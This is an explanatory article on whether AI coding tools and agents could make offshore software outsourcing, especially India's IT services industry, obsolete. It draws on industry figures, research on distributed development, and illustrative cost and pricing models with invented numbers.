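# Could AI Tools Make Offshore Software Outsourcing Obsolete?

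## What offshore software firms sell and how they are paid

Offshore software outsourcing is the practice of buying software work from companies in distant countries where programmers earn less. India is the largest seller, and American clients account for more than half of its exports. Buyers accept the difficulties of distance because wages are lower. AI tools may remove that reason, since the price of the code they write does not depend on where anyone lives, but people who follow the industry disagree about whether they will. *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector* (2024), published by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that the IT services poorer countries export tend to be easily automated, so rich countries might automate the work and bring it home. Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry, expects the opposite, with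 new work in modernising old systems, in data and security, and in governing AI, according to IANS's *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). Investors have leaned towards the gloomier view. The Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares had lost a fifth of its value in 2026 by August, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that clients will pay less for the same work, that firms will employ fewer people, and that the industry will disappear. Prices can fall without employment falling, and both can fall a long way without the industry disappearing.

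### Who does the work, and where

Offshore outsourcing combines two decisions that a company can make separately. Outsourcing means buying work from another company instead of using in-house staff. Offshoring means having work done in a distant, usually cheaper country, by either a supplier or the company's own subsidiary.

| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Own staff** | In-house developers | Captive centre |
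| **Supplier** | Local consultancy, local freelancer | Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) or Infosys working from India; freelancer in another country |

A captive centre is an offshore office that the client company owns; Indians call it a global capability centre, or GCC. A freelancer is a supplier with one employee, whom the client usually finds through an online marketplace. The big Indian firms sit mostly in the bottom right-hand cell, but they also do some work onsite, meaning at or near the client. Infosys did 22.8% of its work onsite in the first quarter of 2026, as its managers told analysts on Infosys' *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). They also mentioned a large captive-centre deal with a regional American bank, so a supplier can earn money from clients who want their own offshore office.

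The distinction between outsourcing and offshoring matters for any forecast. If a bank moves work from TCS to its own office in Bangalore, where the same programmer may do it, outsourcing shrinks but offshoring does not.

Labour arbitrage draws clients to the right-hand column. It means profiting from the wage gap between countries for the same kind of work. Two costs reduce that profit. Coordination cost is the cost of specifying, explaining, handing over and managing work done elsewhere. Verification cost is the cost of checking whether the delivered code is right, including review and testing. In-house teams have both costs too, but distance raises them.

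### Many juniors, few seniors, billed by the hour

The trade began with programmers travelling to clients. In 1974 Burroughs, an American maker of mainframe computers, asked its Indian sales agent, TCS, to supply programmers to install system software for a client in the United States, as Dossani and Kenney recount in *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*. Tariffs and ownership rules kept the work itself out of India until the 1980s, when India loosened the rules and the Unix operating system and the C language let programs run on different makers' machines. TCS then began to write whole programs in India to foreign partners' designs. Business Standard's *35 years of liberalisation* (2026) credits the later boom partly to the worldwide effort to fix old programs that stored years as two digits and so could not handle the year 2000, and partly to the 1991 reforms that opened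 up telecoms, capital and foreign markets. The internet then made it cheap to work with a team on another continent. India's software services exports grew from $23.6 billion in the year to March 2006 to $203.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

Offshore software firms still mainly sold programmers' time after most of the programmers stopped travelling to clients. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours worked, at a rate for each person or a single blended rate for the team. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier sets the price in advance, keeps the gain if it finishes early and bears the loss if it finishes late. Under an outcome-based contract, the client pays for an agreed result, for example by giving the supplier a share of the money it saves. Suppliers have been moving towards outcome-based contracts under pressure from AI.

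When a firm sells hours, it grows by adding people. Dossani and Kenney's figures show this in the early Indian industry. Between 1980 and 1990, software exports rose from $4 million to about $105 million, while revenue per employee went from $16,000 to $16,215, so nearly all of the growth came from added headcount. From 1990 to 2004, exports grew more than a hundredfold, while revenue per employee a little more than doubled.

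The people a firm adds are mostly new graduates. Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector's Traditional Talent Pyramid* describes the usual shape: a large intake of "freshers" at the bottom, with a thin layer of team leads, managers and client executives above them. The shape matters because the client pays for the team and the supplier chooses who is in it. Suppose a supplier sells a team of ten at a blended rate of $25 an hour each. A junior costs the supplier $10 for every hour it bills and a senior costs $30. (All of these numbers are invented.)

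| Team of ten | Client pays per hour | Staff cost per hour | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 juniors, 1 senior | $250 | $120 | $130 (52%) |
| 8 juniors, 2 seniors | $250 | $140 | $110 (44%) |
| 6 juniors, 4 seniors | $250 | $180 | $70 (28%) |

The supplier's margin rises by eight percentage points each time it replaces a senior with a junior. At some point, though, too few experienced people remain to catch the juniors' mistakes, and the supplier loses money on rework or loses the client.

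Juniors also become seniors over time. If two of the eight juniors in the middle row are promoted and the firm hires nobody, the team has six juniors and four seniors. The client pays the same, but the margin falls from 44% to 28%. To restore the original ratio with four seniors, the firm needs sixteen juniors, which means a team of twenty and twice as much work to sell. Otherwise, enough experienced people have to leave. The model therefore needs growth or turnover, preferably both. If a firm stops growing, its costs gradually rise even if no client has asked for a discount.

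Real accounts look roughly like the middle row. At Infosys, employees and subcontractors cost 56.4% of revenue in the year to March 2024, according to IIFL's *Infosys Ltd Management Discussions*, the broker's copy of the company's annual report. Selling and administration cost another 9.4%, and after the remaining costs, such as software and hardware bought for clients, the operating margin was 20.7%. That year Infosys started a five-part programme to raise its margin, and one of the parts was "Efficient pyramid".

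Profit also depends on utilisation, the share of available working time that clients pay for. Firms keep a bench of people between projects so that they can staff new contracts quickly, but these people bring in no revenue. In the year to March 2026, Infosys had a utilisation of 84.4%, excluding trainees. At that rate, a junior who costs the firm $8.44 per hour of available working time costs it $10 per billable hour. Infosys had revenue of a little over $20 billion that year and more than 328,000 staff at the end of it, or about $61,000 per employee.

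A large bench also used to help firms win contracts, because clients with big projects wanted a supplier that could assign hundreds of people to them. AI has weakened that advantage, according to the Reuters report. The pyramid had begun to change shape before 2026. In March 2025, Business Standard described a "diamond", with fewer entry-level staff and a growing middle tier of people with five to thirteen years' experience.

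### What the hours buy

Most of the work is services. The Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025) divides exports for the year to March 2025 into IT services (64.1%), back-office work such as accounting for clients (27.3%), engineering services (5.3%) and software products (3.3%). Within IT services, five kinds of job cover most of what clients buy. They differ a good deal in how easily a client can write down what it wants and then tell whether it got it. They are listed below from easiest to hardest, but the order is a judgement and some projects will not fit it.

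Migration means moving an existing system to a newer language or platform. The old system does what the client wants, so it serves as the specification, and the client can test the new version by running both on the same data and comparing the results. The usual problem is undocumented behaviour that somebody relies on. Infosys told analysts that it had moved three million lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, to a modern design for the car-rental company Hertz, and that AI models cut both the cost and the time by 60%. That figure depends on Infosys's own estimate of what the job would have taken without AI.

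Support means responding to users' problems and keeping systems running. Clients can set targets for it, such as how fast the supplier responds and how long a system may be down, and a computer can log both. But a support team can close a ticket without solving the problem.

In software testing, the client gives the supplier a program and a description of what it should do, and the supplier looks for places where the program doesn't match the description. The quality of this work is hard to check, because when every test passes, the program may be sound or the tests may be weak. One way to find out is to plant known faults in the program and count how many the tests catch.

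Maintenance means fixing faults and making small changes in software already in use. A single fault is easy to describe, and its repair is easy to confirm. It is harder to tell whether the repair has broken something elsewhere, and in an old, poorly documented system only people who have worked on it for years may know where to look. Clients who change maintenance suppliers pay again for the new supplier to build up that knowledge.

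New applications are the hardest software to buy from a distant firm. Clients often learn what they want by seeing a first version that is wrong, and much of what the developers need to know is something the program's future users know but have not written down. Dossani and Kenney likewise argue that, for custom software in general, being close to the client matters most when nobody has written down the necessary knowledge.

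Their account also explains why programming moved offshore before other software work. Once programs no longer depended on a particular machine, a programmer needed little more than a workstation and a specification, and did not have to know what kind of application the code was for. By 2003 India received 16.4% of world spending on applications development but less than 1% of spending on consulting, the work of finding out what the client needs. American rates were about $25 an hour for applications development and $80 to $120 for consulting. India was getting the work that someone else had already specified, which is also the work a client can most easily describe to an AI tool.

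### How big the industry is

Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates the Indian tech industry's revenue at $315 billion for the year to March 2026, up 6.1%. IT services make up $149 billion of that, engineering and research work $63 billion, back-office services $59 billion, software products $23 billion and hardware $21 billion. Exports account for $246 billion of the total. Nasscom's president puts the industry's workforce at about 5.95 million people, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*.

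Official export figures are lower. The Reserve Bank's survey put exports at $221.4 billion for the same year, up 8.2%, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26* (2026). Suppliers delivered 91.7% of these exports from off-site, and 54.1% went to the United States. The $203.7 billion in the history above is the Reserve Bank's balance-of-payments figure. These figures cover slightly different things, so growth rates are meaningful only within one series.

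Estimates of India's share of the world market also depend on which revenue is counted. *India's Technology Services* (2026), a report from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, puts the share at nearly 20% of $1.3 trillion, using an older revenue total of $265 billion. According to a footnote, only about $190 billion of that total comes from technology and back-office services. Counting only those services, the share is closer to 15%.

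Sales by the large listed suppliers are shrinking relative to India's software services exports. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) calculates that the ten biggest had combined sales of $93.3 billion in the year to March 2026, equal to 45.8% of those exports on the balance-of-payments measure, down from 71.9% eight years earlier. It gives the spread of captive centres as one possible explanation. *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026), by Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov, counts 2,117 of these centres in India, with 2.36 million staff and $98.4 billion in revenue. That is slightly more than the ten suppliers' sales, although a captive centre mostly bills its own parent company. Nasscom does not state how much of the $98.4 billion is included in the $315 billion, so adding the two could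 count some revenue twice.

India has never been the only software exporter. Dossani and Kenney give software exports for 2001 of $6.2 billion for India and $6.5 billion for Ireland, where American companies adapted their own products for European buyers. Poland and four other Eastern European countries together exported about $0.5 billion, the Philippines $0.15 billion and Brazil $0.1 billion. Vietnam and Mexico had started exporting only in the 1990s. These figures are far too old to show the industries' present size, but the countries already served different markets. Eastern Europe sold mostly to Western Europe, the Philippines sold to the United States, and Brazil, with $7.7 billion in total software sales, worked almost entirely for domestic clients.

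### What the AI tools do

An AI coding assistant suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types and answers questions about unfamiliar files. The programmer accepts, edits or rejects its suggestions. GitHub Copilot began as this kind of tool, and Infosys has given it to more than 30,000 of its developers.

An AI coding agent carries out a software task over many steps with little supervision. A person describes the task, perhaps by pasting in a fault report. The agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests, and uses any error messages to try again until the tests pass or it gives up. A person then reviews the result. An AI assistant only reduces the hours a developer spends on the work, whereas with an agent people mainly describe the task and check the result, as a client does when it sends work to Bangalore.

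Both tools put pressure on a business that sells hours of labour. AI price deflation is the fall in what clients pay for the same work because AI reduces the labour in it. The chief financial officer of Infosys told analysts in April 2026 that, because of competition, most of the productivity gain goes back to the client. How far a buyer will go in replacing people also depends on what the software is for. Good-enough output is work below the best available quality that still meets the buyer's need at the price. A company may accept it for a tool that twenty staff use to book meeting rooms, but will want much higher quality for its payroll system.

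## What offshoring saved and cost before AI tools

*What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?* compares a Dutch software company's own team with the team it hired from an Indian vendor. Judging by salaries alone, the company could have saved up to 90%. But the Indian team's hourly cost took three years to become comparable with the Dutch team's, and the company needed five years to get close to breaking even.

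Part of the salary gap disappears because the client pays the supplier's rate, which also covers benefits, training, management and profit. Accelerance's *The true costs of offshore software outsourcing*, a guide from a company in the trade, gives the example of a programmer on $30,000 a year who costs the supplier $22 an hour and the client $43, roughly three times the salary. These rates are old, and suppliers negotiate rates contract by contract, so a rough current figure has to come from their accounts. Infosys's revenue of about $61,000 per employee works out at some $36 per billable hour, if a full year is 2,000 hours and clients pay for 84.4% of them. That average mixes Indian work with more expensive onsite work and includes staff who don't bill clients, so the rates in actual contracts will vary widely around it.

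Some of the work also has to stay near the client. CIO Insight's *What's The Real Cost of Your Offshore Operations?* uses example rates of $85 an hour at the client's site and $12 in India. These rates are also old, but they make the calculation easy to follow.

| | Cost per hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the client's site | $85.00 | none |
| Everyone in India, with no extra costs | $12.00 | 86% |
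| 30% of the team onsite, 70% in India | $33.90 | 60% |
| The same team, plus $20 an hour for extra processes and infrastructure | $53.90 | 37% |

Savings of this size occur in practice, but not reliably. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, cite earlier work that put realised savings at 20 to 50%, and also found that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or cost more than before. McKinsey estimated that offshoring in general saved 58 cents for each dollar of work moved, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Truth and consequences of offshoring*, a critique of the wider economic benefits that McKinsey inferred from that figure. Good measurements are scarce. Šmite, Calefato and Wohlin (2015), in *Cost Savings in Global Software Engineering*, subtitled "Where's the Evidence?", observed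 that companies kept moving work offshore in the hope of cutting expenses.

### Where the saving went

Dibbern and colleagues studied the extra costs of six projects that a large German financial firm had given to Indian vendors. They defined extra cost as all the time, effort and resources that the client spent beyond its payments to the vendor. The firm had never recorded these hours, and one project manager said of the original business case that "nobody has paid attention to this business case ever again". The researchers therefore rated each project's extra cost from 27 interviews with the firm's managers and staff and with vendor employees. They deliberately chose both successful and disappointing projects, so their findings can be used to explain why costs differ but not to estimate how often projects overrun.

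The rows below are ordered by how much knowledge of the client's business and systems each project required, from most to least.

| Project | Kind of work | Client's extra cost | Quality problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | Development | High | Yes |
| Billing for large corporate payments | Development | High | Yes |
| Payment platform | Maintenance | Medium to high | Yes |
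| Payment software at a European subsidiary | Maintenance | Medium to high | Yes |
| Corporate customers' access to payments | Maintenance | Low | No |
| Financial web portal | Development | Low to medium | Yes |

Offshoring's extra costs rose with the amount of client-specific knowledge the work required, and most of them came from the difficulty of teaching that knowledge to someone else.

Specifications took more work than the client had planned. Vendor staff tended to build exactly what the document described, so anything missing from the document was also missing from the program. On the web portal, the business side drew a storyboard because the vendor's staff didn't ask questions. The German managers attributed this to Indian deference to hierarchy, but a vendor's representative on the billing project said culture was never a problem. Dibbern and colleagues acknowledge that a research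 team educated in Germany might lean towards the German account.

Knowledge transfer was worst on the current-account system, which the firm had built up over almost 30 years. It contained business rules that the business unit itself had forgotten. The plan gave the vendor 60% of the work, but one manager estimated the client's own staff did 70% of it. Some of them had to fly to India to help with testing.

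Supervision cost money even when the vendor's staff came to Germany. The billing project's manager needed three more people to coordinate them, which cost about €600,000. On the current-account system, the client's business side built its own technical version of some of the work to check the vendor's, so the client paid for some work that it also did itself.

Staff turnover made the client pay for the same teaching twice. Interviewees complained about turnover on all three maintenance projects and on the billing project, where one key person learned the system and then left. Some of it was deliberate. One vendor started projects with experienced people and later replaced them with less experienced ones, and another vendor's representative said the company wanted turnover because it needed fresh people. This fits a staffing pyramid that depends on people leaving. In the Dutch case, teaching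 replacements was the largest cost to get under control. But turnover can't explain all the extra costs, because they were also high on the current-account project, which had little turnover.

The other problems led to rework. Five of the six projects delivered lower quality than the client expected, and those projects ran past their deadlines while the client kept paying people to manage them.

The researchers found that physical distance added costs. Difficult points took several rounds of calls and emails, when the two sides could have settled them in the same room with a sheet of paper. The researchers found no extra costs from time zones, which people often blame first.

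Larsen et al. (2012), writing about offshoring in general, note that decision makers often fail to estimate these costs and are then surprised by them. The contract includes the supplier's rate but not the costs of coordination and verification.

### Delay

The best-known measurement of delay comes from Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) used two years of records of every code change in two Lucent departments. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other in the American Midwest and Ireland. The study measured the days between the first and last edit for each change.

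| | Changes studied | One site | More than one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and India | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| United States and Ireland | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

Work split across sites took about two and a half times as long as work done at one site in both departments, which had different people, products and tools. But once the researchers accounted for the size of each change, how many parts of the system it touched, how urgent it was and how many people worked on it, being spread over several sites no longer made a significant difference. Split changes took longer mainly because they involved more people.

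Distance could still be responsible for the delay. If work across sites needs more people than the same work would at one site, then distance slows the work by adding people, which is how Herbsleb and Mockus interpret it. Their staff survey helps explain why. People dealt with about 16 colleagues a week at their own site and 5 elsewhere. They had to wait for information or a decision roughly twice a month in both cases, but a wait lasted 2.4 days when the answer had to come from another site and 0.9 days when it didn't. These are calendar days, and people do other things while they wait, so a change that takes 12.7 days to finish does not require two and a half times as much labour.

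Later results vary. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) summarises a study of IBM's Jazz project, in which the number of sites had almost no correlation with how long a task took. In *Work Dispersion, Process-Based Learning and Offshore Software Development Performance*, Ramasubbu, Mithas and colleagues (2008) studied an Indian-style offshore supplier with very disciplined processes and found that a 1% increase in how widely a project spread its work was associated with about 0.7% lower productivity. Yet in *Configuring global software teams*, Ramasubbu, Cataldo and colleagues (2011) examined 362 projects at four firms and found that projects with more sites produced more code per hour. Both findings can be true, since a single change may move slowly between sites while the project as a whole gains from doing many things in parallel.

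### Is offshore code worse?

Both Ramasubbu papers point to lower quality when work is spread out. In the 42 projects of the 2008 paper, a 1% increase in spread went with about 1.5% lower quality, although investment in structured processes reduced the effect. In the 2011 paper, projects with more sites had more defects for the same amount of code. These results give the common belief some support. But "offshore" combines distance, a contract with another company, a junior team, and the ability of the individual programmers, and a buyer who is unhappy with the result can't easily tell which is responsible.

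Bird and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of distance by studying Windows Vista, which Microsoft wrote entirely in-house, with developers in North America, Europe and Asia. They counted failures in more than 3,000 of its component files during the six months after release. Components written by people in several places failed 9.2% more often than components written in one place. After the researchers adjusted for the number of developers on each component, the difference shrank to 4.6% and narrowly missed statistical significance. Failures also didn't rise steadily with distance. Before that adjustment, components split between buildings on one campus that used different cafeterias had 16% more failures than components from a single building, while those split between continents had 5% fewer.

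The Vista study has limits. It counted a component written wholly in Hyderabad as the work of one place, so it compared split work with unsplit work, not India with America. All the developers had the same employer, tools and pay scale, and Microsoft had moved experienced staff from its American headquarters to Hyderabad to get the work going. Bird and colleagues say they have no reason to expect the same result from outsourced work. Posnett and colleagues then argued that the kinds of files in the study had biased it. *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?* (Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2013) rechecked the question on Microsoft's Office 2010 and found a statistically significant difference, but one too small for practitioners to worry about. Bird and Nagappan co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent check. Still, distance seems to do little harm to quality for a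 company that runs its captive centre well.

Contract terms are much harder to judge. A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to economise on staff, and a time-and-materials contract pays it for correcting its own mistakes, so either could hurt quality. At the German firm, the one time-and-materials project was the one with low extra costs and no quality problems. But two of the vendor's staff on that project already knew the client's systems from other projects, which may have mattered more than the contract. In the 2011 data, three firms worked at fixed prices and one by the hour, so nobody can separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the firm.

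The evidence against inexperienced teams is stronger. Dibbern and colleagues heard repeated complaints about vendor teams with many members straight from university, and they concluded that inexperience raised every kind of extra cost they studied. Experienced vendor staff helped, but not enough to rescue a project that needed a lot of inside knowledge. The 2011 paper suggests why suppliers don't send better teams. Profits were highest when most of the staff and most of the experience were offshore, and the most profitable arrangements were among the worst for quality and productivity. Quality was best when either headcount or experience was balanced between the two sites and the other was weighted towards the customer's site. The client therefore bears a good part of the cost of an inexperienced team.

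None of these researchers gave programmers in different countries the same task, so their studies can't rank programmers' ability by country. Bird and colleagues reproduce defect counts from a mobile-network project at Motorola. Bangalore wrote the most code, 165,000 lines, with 0.5 defects per thousand lines. Two teams in Illinois had 0.8 and 1.3, Beijing had 0.7 and Singapore 0.1. The parts may not have been equally difficult, so the ranking means little, but there is no clear gap between rich and poor countries in these figures.

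By 2007, India also had more software firms at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model than any other country. The model grades how disciplined a firm's development processes are on a scale from one to five. But certification did not guarantee a well-run project. The manager of the German firm's web portal was astonished to be tracking the plan personally when the vendor had the highest certification.

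The evidence suggests that poor offshore quality came less from where the programmers lived than from how little they knew about the client and how few experienced people the supplier assigned. This is a judgement, because no study varied these factors one at a time.

### Two forecasts that failed

In the mid-2000s some writers expected offshoring to put software engineers in rich countries out of work, including the most skilled (Hira and Hira 2005, cited in Dossani and Kenney). The number of programmers in the United States did fall, from 570,000 in 1995 to about 450,000 in 2005, while India's share of programmers working on American software rose from 3% to over 30%. Dossani and Kenney attribute the fall partly to offshoring and partly to the automation of routine programming. But total employment in the American software industry nearly doubled over the same decade, from 1.5 million to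 2.9 million, even as Indian software exporters grew from 27,500 staff to 513,000. The pessimists had underestimated how much demand for software would grow and how much work other than programming would stay in America. These figures end in 2005, so later losses are possible.

In the 2010s, enthusiasts for robotic process automation made the opposite forecast, that it would end offshore office work because a script would cost less than any clerk, however low the wage. The software follows a script to work through screens and forms as a clerk would, for example by copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. India's back-office services still brought in $59 billion in the year to March 2026, so the trade survived, though that total doesn't show how many clerks the scripts replaced. Scripts work badly when a form's layout changes or an unforeseen case comes up, and people had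 to handle the exceptions and keep the scripts running. AI agents can handle far more of those exceptions, so the failure of the forecast about scripts is only weak evidence that a forecast about agents will fail too.

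## How AI changes the arithmetic of price and quality

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, is a prominent advocate of the forecast that AI agents will succeed where scripts failed. In February 2026 he said that IT services and business-process outsourcing would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years", according to Business Today's *‘IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs’* (2026). He argues this will happen because AI tools can write code, handle customer support and audit accounts at close to zero cost for each additional task, as Dhanam's *AI may erase India’s IT services and BPO industries within five years* reports. He still thinks India could become the world's largest exporter of AI-based goods and services within fifteen years.

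Agrawal, a partner at the consultancy AlixPartners, points out in *AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Outsourcing* (2026) that companies could outsource work because they could define, standardise and monitor it, and that AI is now automating many of the same routine tasks. Some executives already talk about "agent-shoring", or using AI agents where they would once have hired an offshore team. LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) describes Patrick Husting, an American developer who had hired offshore programmers for 15 years. When one he had worked with for a decade asked for more work, Husting turned him away because he could now do the projects alone with AI tools. An early essay, *AI Will Kill Offshoring*, adds that a small local team using AI also avoids the costs of distance, so the savings from AI alone don't have to exceed those from lower offshore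 wages.

The trade economist Richard Baldwin (2024), in *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, argues the opposite. Remote workers in rich countries tend to be more productive and more expensive than those in poorer ones. AI narrows the gap in productivity and quality but not the gap in wages, so the cheaper workers become better value. Baldwin therefore expects trade in services to grow.

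Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) reported in Harvard Business Review on an experiment with 200 online professionals, half of them American and half South African. Everyone drafted an email, wrote an advertising concept and analysed some sales figures, and half of each group used AI. The researchers scored the answers with a grading rubric. The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI, but AI raised the South Africans' scores more. The researchers then paid American professionals to guess whether an American or a foreigner had written each answer. They guessed right 60% of the time for answers written without AI, and did no better than chance for answers written with it.

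The result is weaker evidence for software than it may look. None of the tasks involved programming, and all three were short and self-contained, so they left out the client-specific knowledge that caused most of the trouble at the German financial firm. The guessing test also started from a low base, since a coin toss would be right half the time. But others share Baldwin's view. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) thinks AI and remote-work platforms could create "virtual migrants", who serve customers in rich countries without leaving home. Watson says in *Agent-Shoring Doesn’t Replace Offshore Developers* that AI makes good offshore developers more useful, though he runs a company that supplies them.

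The two sides disagree mainly about how much AI can do without a person. In a 2024 talk, Baldwin compared generative AI to Microsoft Office and said it does not work on its own. Coding agents have since made that premise much weaker. According to IESE Business School, the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs also treat autonomy as the deciding factor, because AI that can carry out long tasks by itself may replace the least knowledgeable workers instead of helping them. But agents still need someone to describe the task and check the result, and that person could be an offshore worker in Bangalore.

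Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, looked for either effect in company hiring. They compared large companies that adopted GitHub Copilot at different times because their GitHub contracts came up for review on different dates, set before Copilot existed. Among the 4,509 companies with staff in India, technical hiring a year after the review was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the home country. This does not support Baldwin's prediction, but the estimate for India is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a third. The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot was mostly an assistant.

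The evidence on hiring doesn't settle the question, so the three models below use invented numbers to illustrate what would have to be true for each side to be right.

### When the wage gap no longer pays for distance

Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours without AI. A developer costs $100 an hour at home and $35 an hour offshore. Sending the work abroad adds a coordination cost, F, of $20,000. AI lets developers in both countries work k times as fast, so the job takes 1,000 ÷ k hours. Offshoring pays when the wages it saves exceed the coordination cost:

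(100 − 35) × 1,000 ÷ k > 20,000

This holds as long as k is below 3.25.

| AI's productivity multiple (k) | Cost at home | Cost offshore, including F | Saving from offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | $100,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 (45%) |
| 2 | $50,000 | $37,500 | $12,500 (25%) |
| 3.25 | $30,769 | $30,769 | none |
| 5 | $20,000 | $27,000 | −$7,000 |

The starting saving of 45% is realistic, since earlier research reported savings of 20 to 50% on real projects. The offshore wage is 35% of the home wage in every row. Offshoring stops saving money because there are fewer and fewer hours in which to earn back the $20,000. *It's Time to Rethink the Offshore Development Model* likewise argues that coordination becomes a larger part of the bill when coding gets cheaper.

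A lower offshore wage would not help much. If the supplier cut its rate from $35 to $20 an hour, the threshold would rise only from 3.25 to 4. Once k passes 5, the whole job costs less than $20,000 at home, so offshoring would not save money even if the offshore developers worked for free.

Khosla's conclusion therefore follows if k grows large and F stays the same. But AI may reduce F too. Raymond and Dillon suggest that language models can ease communication between people who speak different languages, and that coding assistants can help developers interpret specifications and navigate unfamiliar code. Offshore developers may gain the most, because they have less access to what people at headquarters know informally. The threshold depends heavily on how F responds.

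| What AI does to the $20,000 coordination cost | Offshoring pays when |
|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | k is below 3.25 |
| Shrinks half of it as fast as the coding hours, and leaves the other half | k is below 5.5 |
| Halves it once | k is below 6.5 |
| Shrinks all of it as fast as the coding hours | always |

The last row has no threshold because every cost on both sides falls by the same proportion, so offshoring saves 45% no matter how much AI speeds up the work.

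The second row seems most plausible. AI can read a 30-year-old banking system and recover rules that the bank's staff have forgotten, because the rules are in the code, but it can't recover a requirement that exists only in a future user's head. Only some of the coordination cost should therefore fall along with coding time.

Baldwin's argument also fits this model if AI speeds up offshore developers more than home developers, but the difference would have to be large for offshoring to save money. Suppose AI makes home developers four times as fast, so that the job costs $25,000 at home. With F still at $20,000, offshore developers would need to become more than seven times as fast.

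WWT's *The Case for Rethinking Offshore Development in the AI Era* makes a similar comparison with more realistic costs, though WWT is a technology supplier and has an interest in companies buying AI tools. The paper considers a year's work by ten engineers, who cost $175,000 each in the United States and $50,000 each in India. The first three columns below are WWT's figures. The last is a further calculation in which the offshore team gets the same agents as the local one.

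| | Offshore, no AI | Local, coding tools | Local, agents | Offshore, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Labour | $500,000 | $1,225,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Managing the vendor | $100,000 | none | none | $100,000 |
| AI tools | none | $2,520 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Delay and rework | $175,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $175,000 |
| Total | $775,000 | about $1,248,000 | $760,000 | $525,000 |

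WWT concludes that a local team with agents costs about the same as an offshore team. It describes the local team as four to five people but budgets for only four, and a fifth would bring the total to $935,000. More importantly, only the local team has agents in this comparison. When both teams have them, the offshore team is about 30% cheaper, even though the last column keeps every cost of distance unchanged. The offshore advantage would disappear only if the job needed about two engineers.

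Whether AI makes offshoring obsolete therefore depends on the size of the job as well as how good the agents are. Offshoring stops paying when a job has become so small that explaining it to somebody abroad costs more than the wages saved. This will happen to small projects first.

### Good-enough software at a low price

So far every option has delivered the same software. In practice buyers choose between better and worse work at different prices. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and each buyer has a number t, the amount in dollars that perfect software would be worth to that buyer. A buyer who pays a price gains

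t × quality − price

and picks the option with the largest gain, or buys nothing if every option would bring a loss.

Offshore work has a quality of 0.7 and costs $30, while home work has a quality of 0.9 and costs $100. A buyer with t = 100 gains $40 from offshore work and would lose $10 on home work, so this buyer goes offshore. Offshore work is worth its price once t passes 30 ÷ 0.7, or about 43. Home work becomes the better choice once its extra 0.2 of quality is worth the extra $70, which happens at t = 70 ÷ 0.2 = 350. Offshore firms therefore serve buyers with t between about 43 and 350.

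AI now becomes available with a quality of 0.6 at a price of $5. It is worse than either kind of human work, but the buyer with t = 100 gains $55 from it and leaves the offshore firm. The buyer with t = 300 stays with the offshore firm, gaining $180 from its work, compared with $175 from AI and $170 from home work. The table shows what happens when first the offshore firms and then the home developers start using AI themselves.

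| What changes | AI alone serves | Offshore serves | Home serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | nobody | 43 to 350 | above 350 |
| AI alone: quality 0.6, price $5 | 8 to 250 | 250 to 350 | above 350 |
| Offshore firms use AI: 0.8, $20 | 8 to 75 | 75 to 800 | above 800 |
| Home developers use AI: 0.95, $60 | 8 to 75 | 75 to 267 | above 267 |

Buyers at the cheap end of the offshore market switch to using AI alone. If offshore firms adopt AI before their rivals do, they win back most of those buyers and take many from home developers, which is roughly what Baldwin predicts. Home developers then win back many of the buyers they lost when they adopt AI as well. The offshore firms' advantage in the third row is temporary unless AI helps weaker developers more.

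These ranges don't show how many buyers fall within them, and those numbers can reverse the result. The next table shows the offshore firms' sales in two invented markets of 1,000 buyers. In one, the buyers' values of t are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. In the other, most buyers are small. Every buyer has a t of at least 10, and each time t doubles, the number of buyers above it halves.

| | Even spread: buyers | Even spread: sales | Mostly small: buyers | Mostly small: sales |
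|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 307 | $9,200 | 205 | $6,100 |
| AI alone arrives | 100 | $3,000 | 11 | $300 |
| Offshore firms use AI | 725 | $14,500 | 121 | $2,400 |
| Home developers use AI | 192 | $3,800 | 96 | $1,900 |

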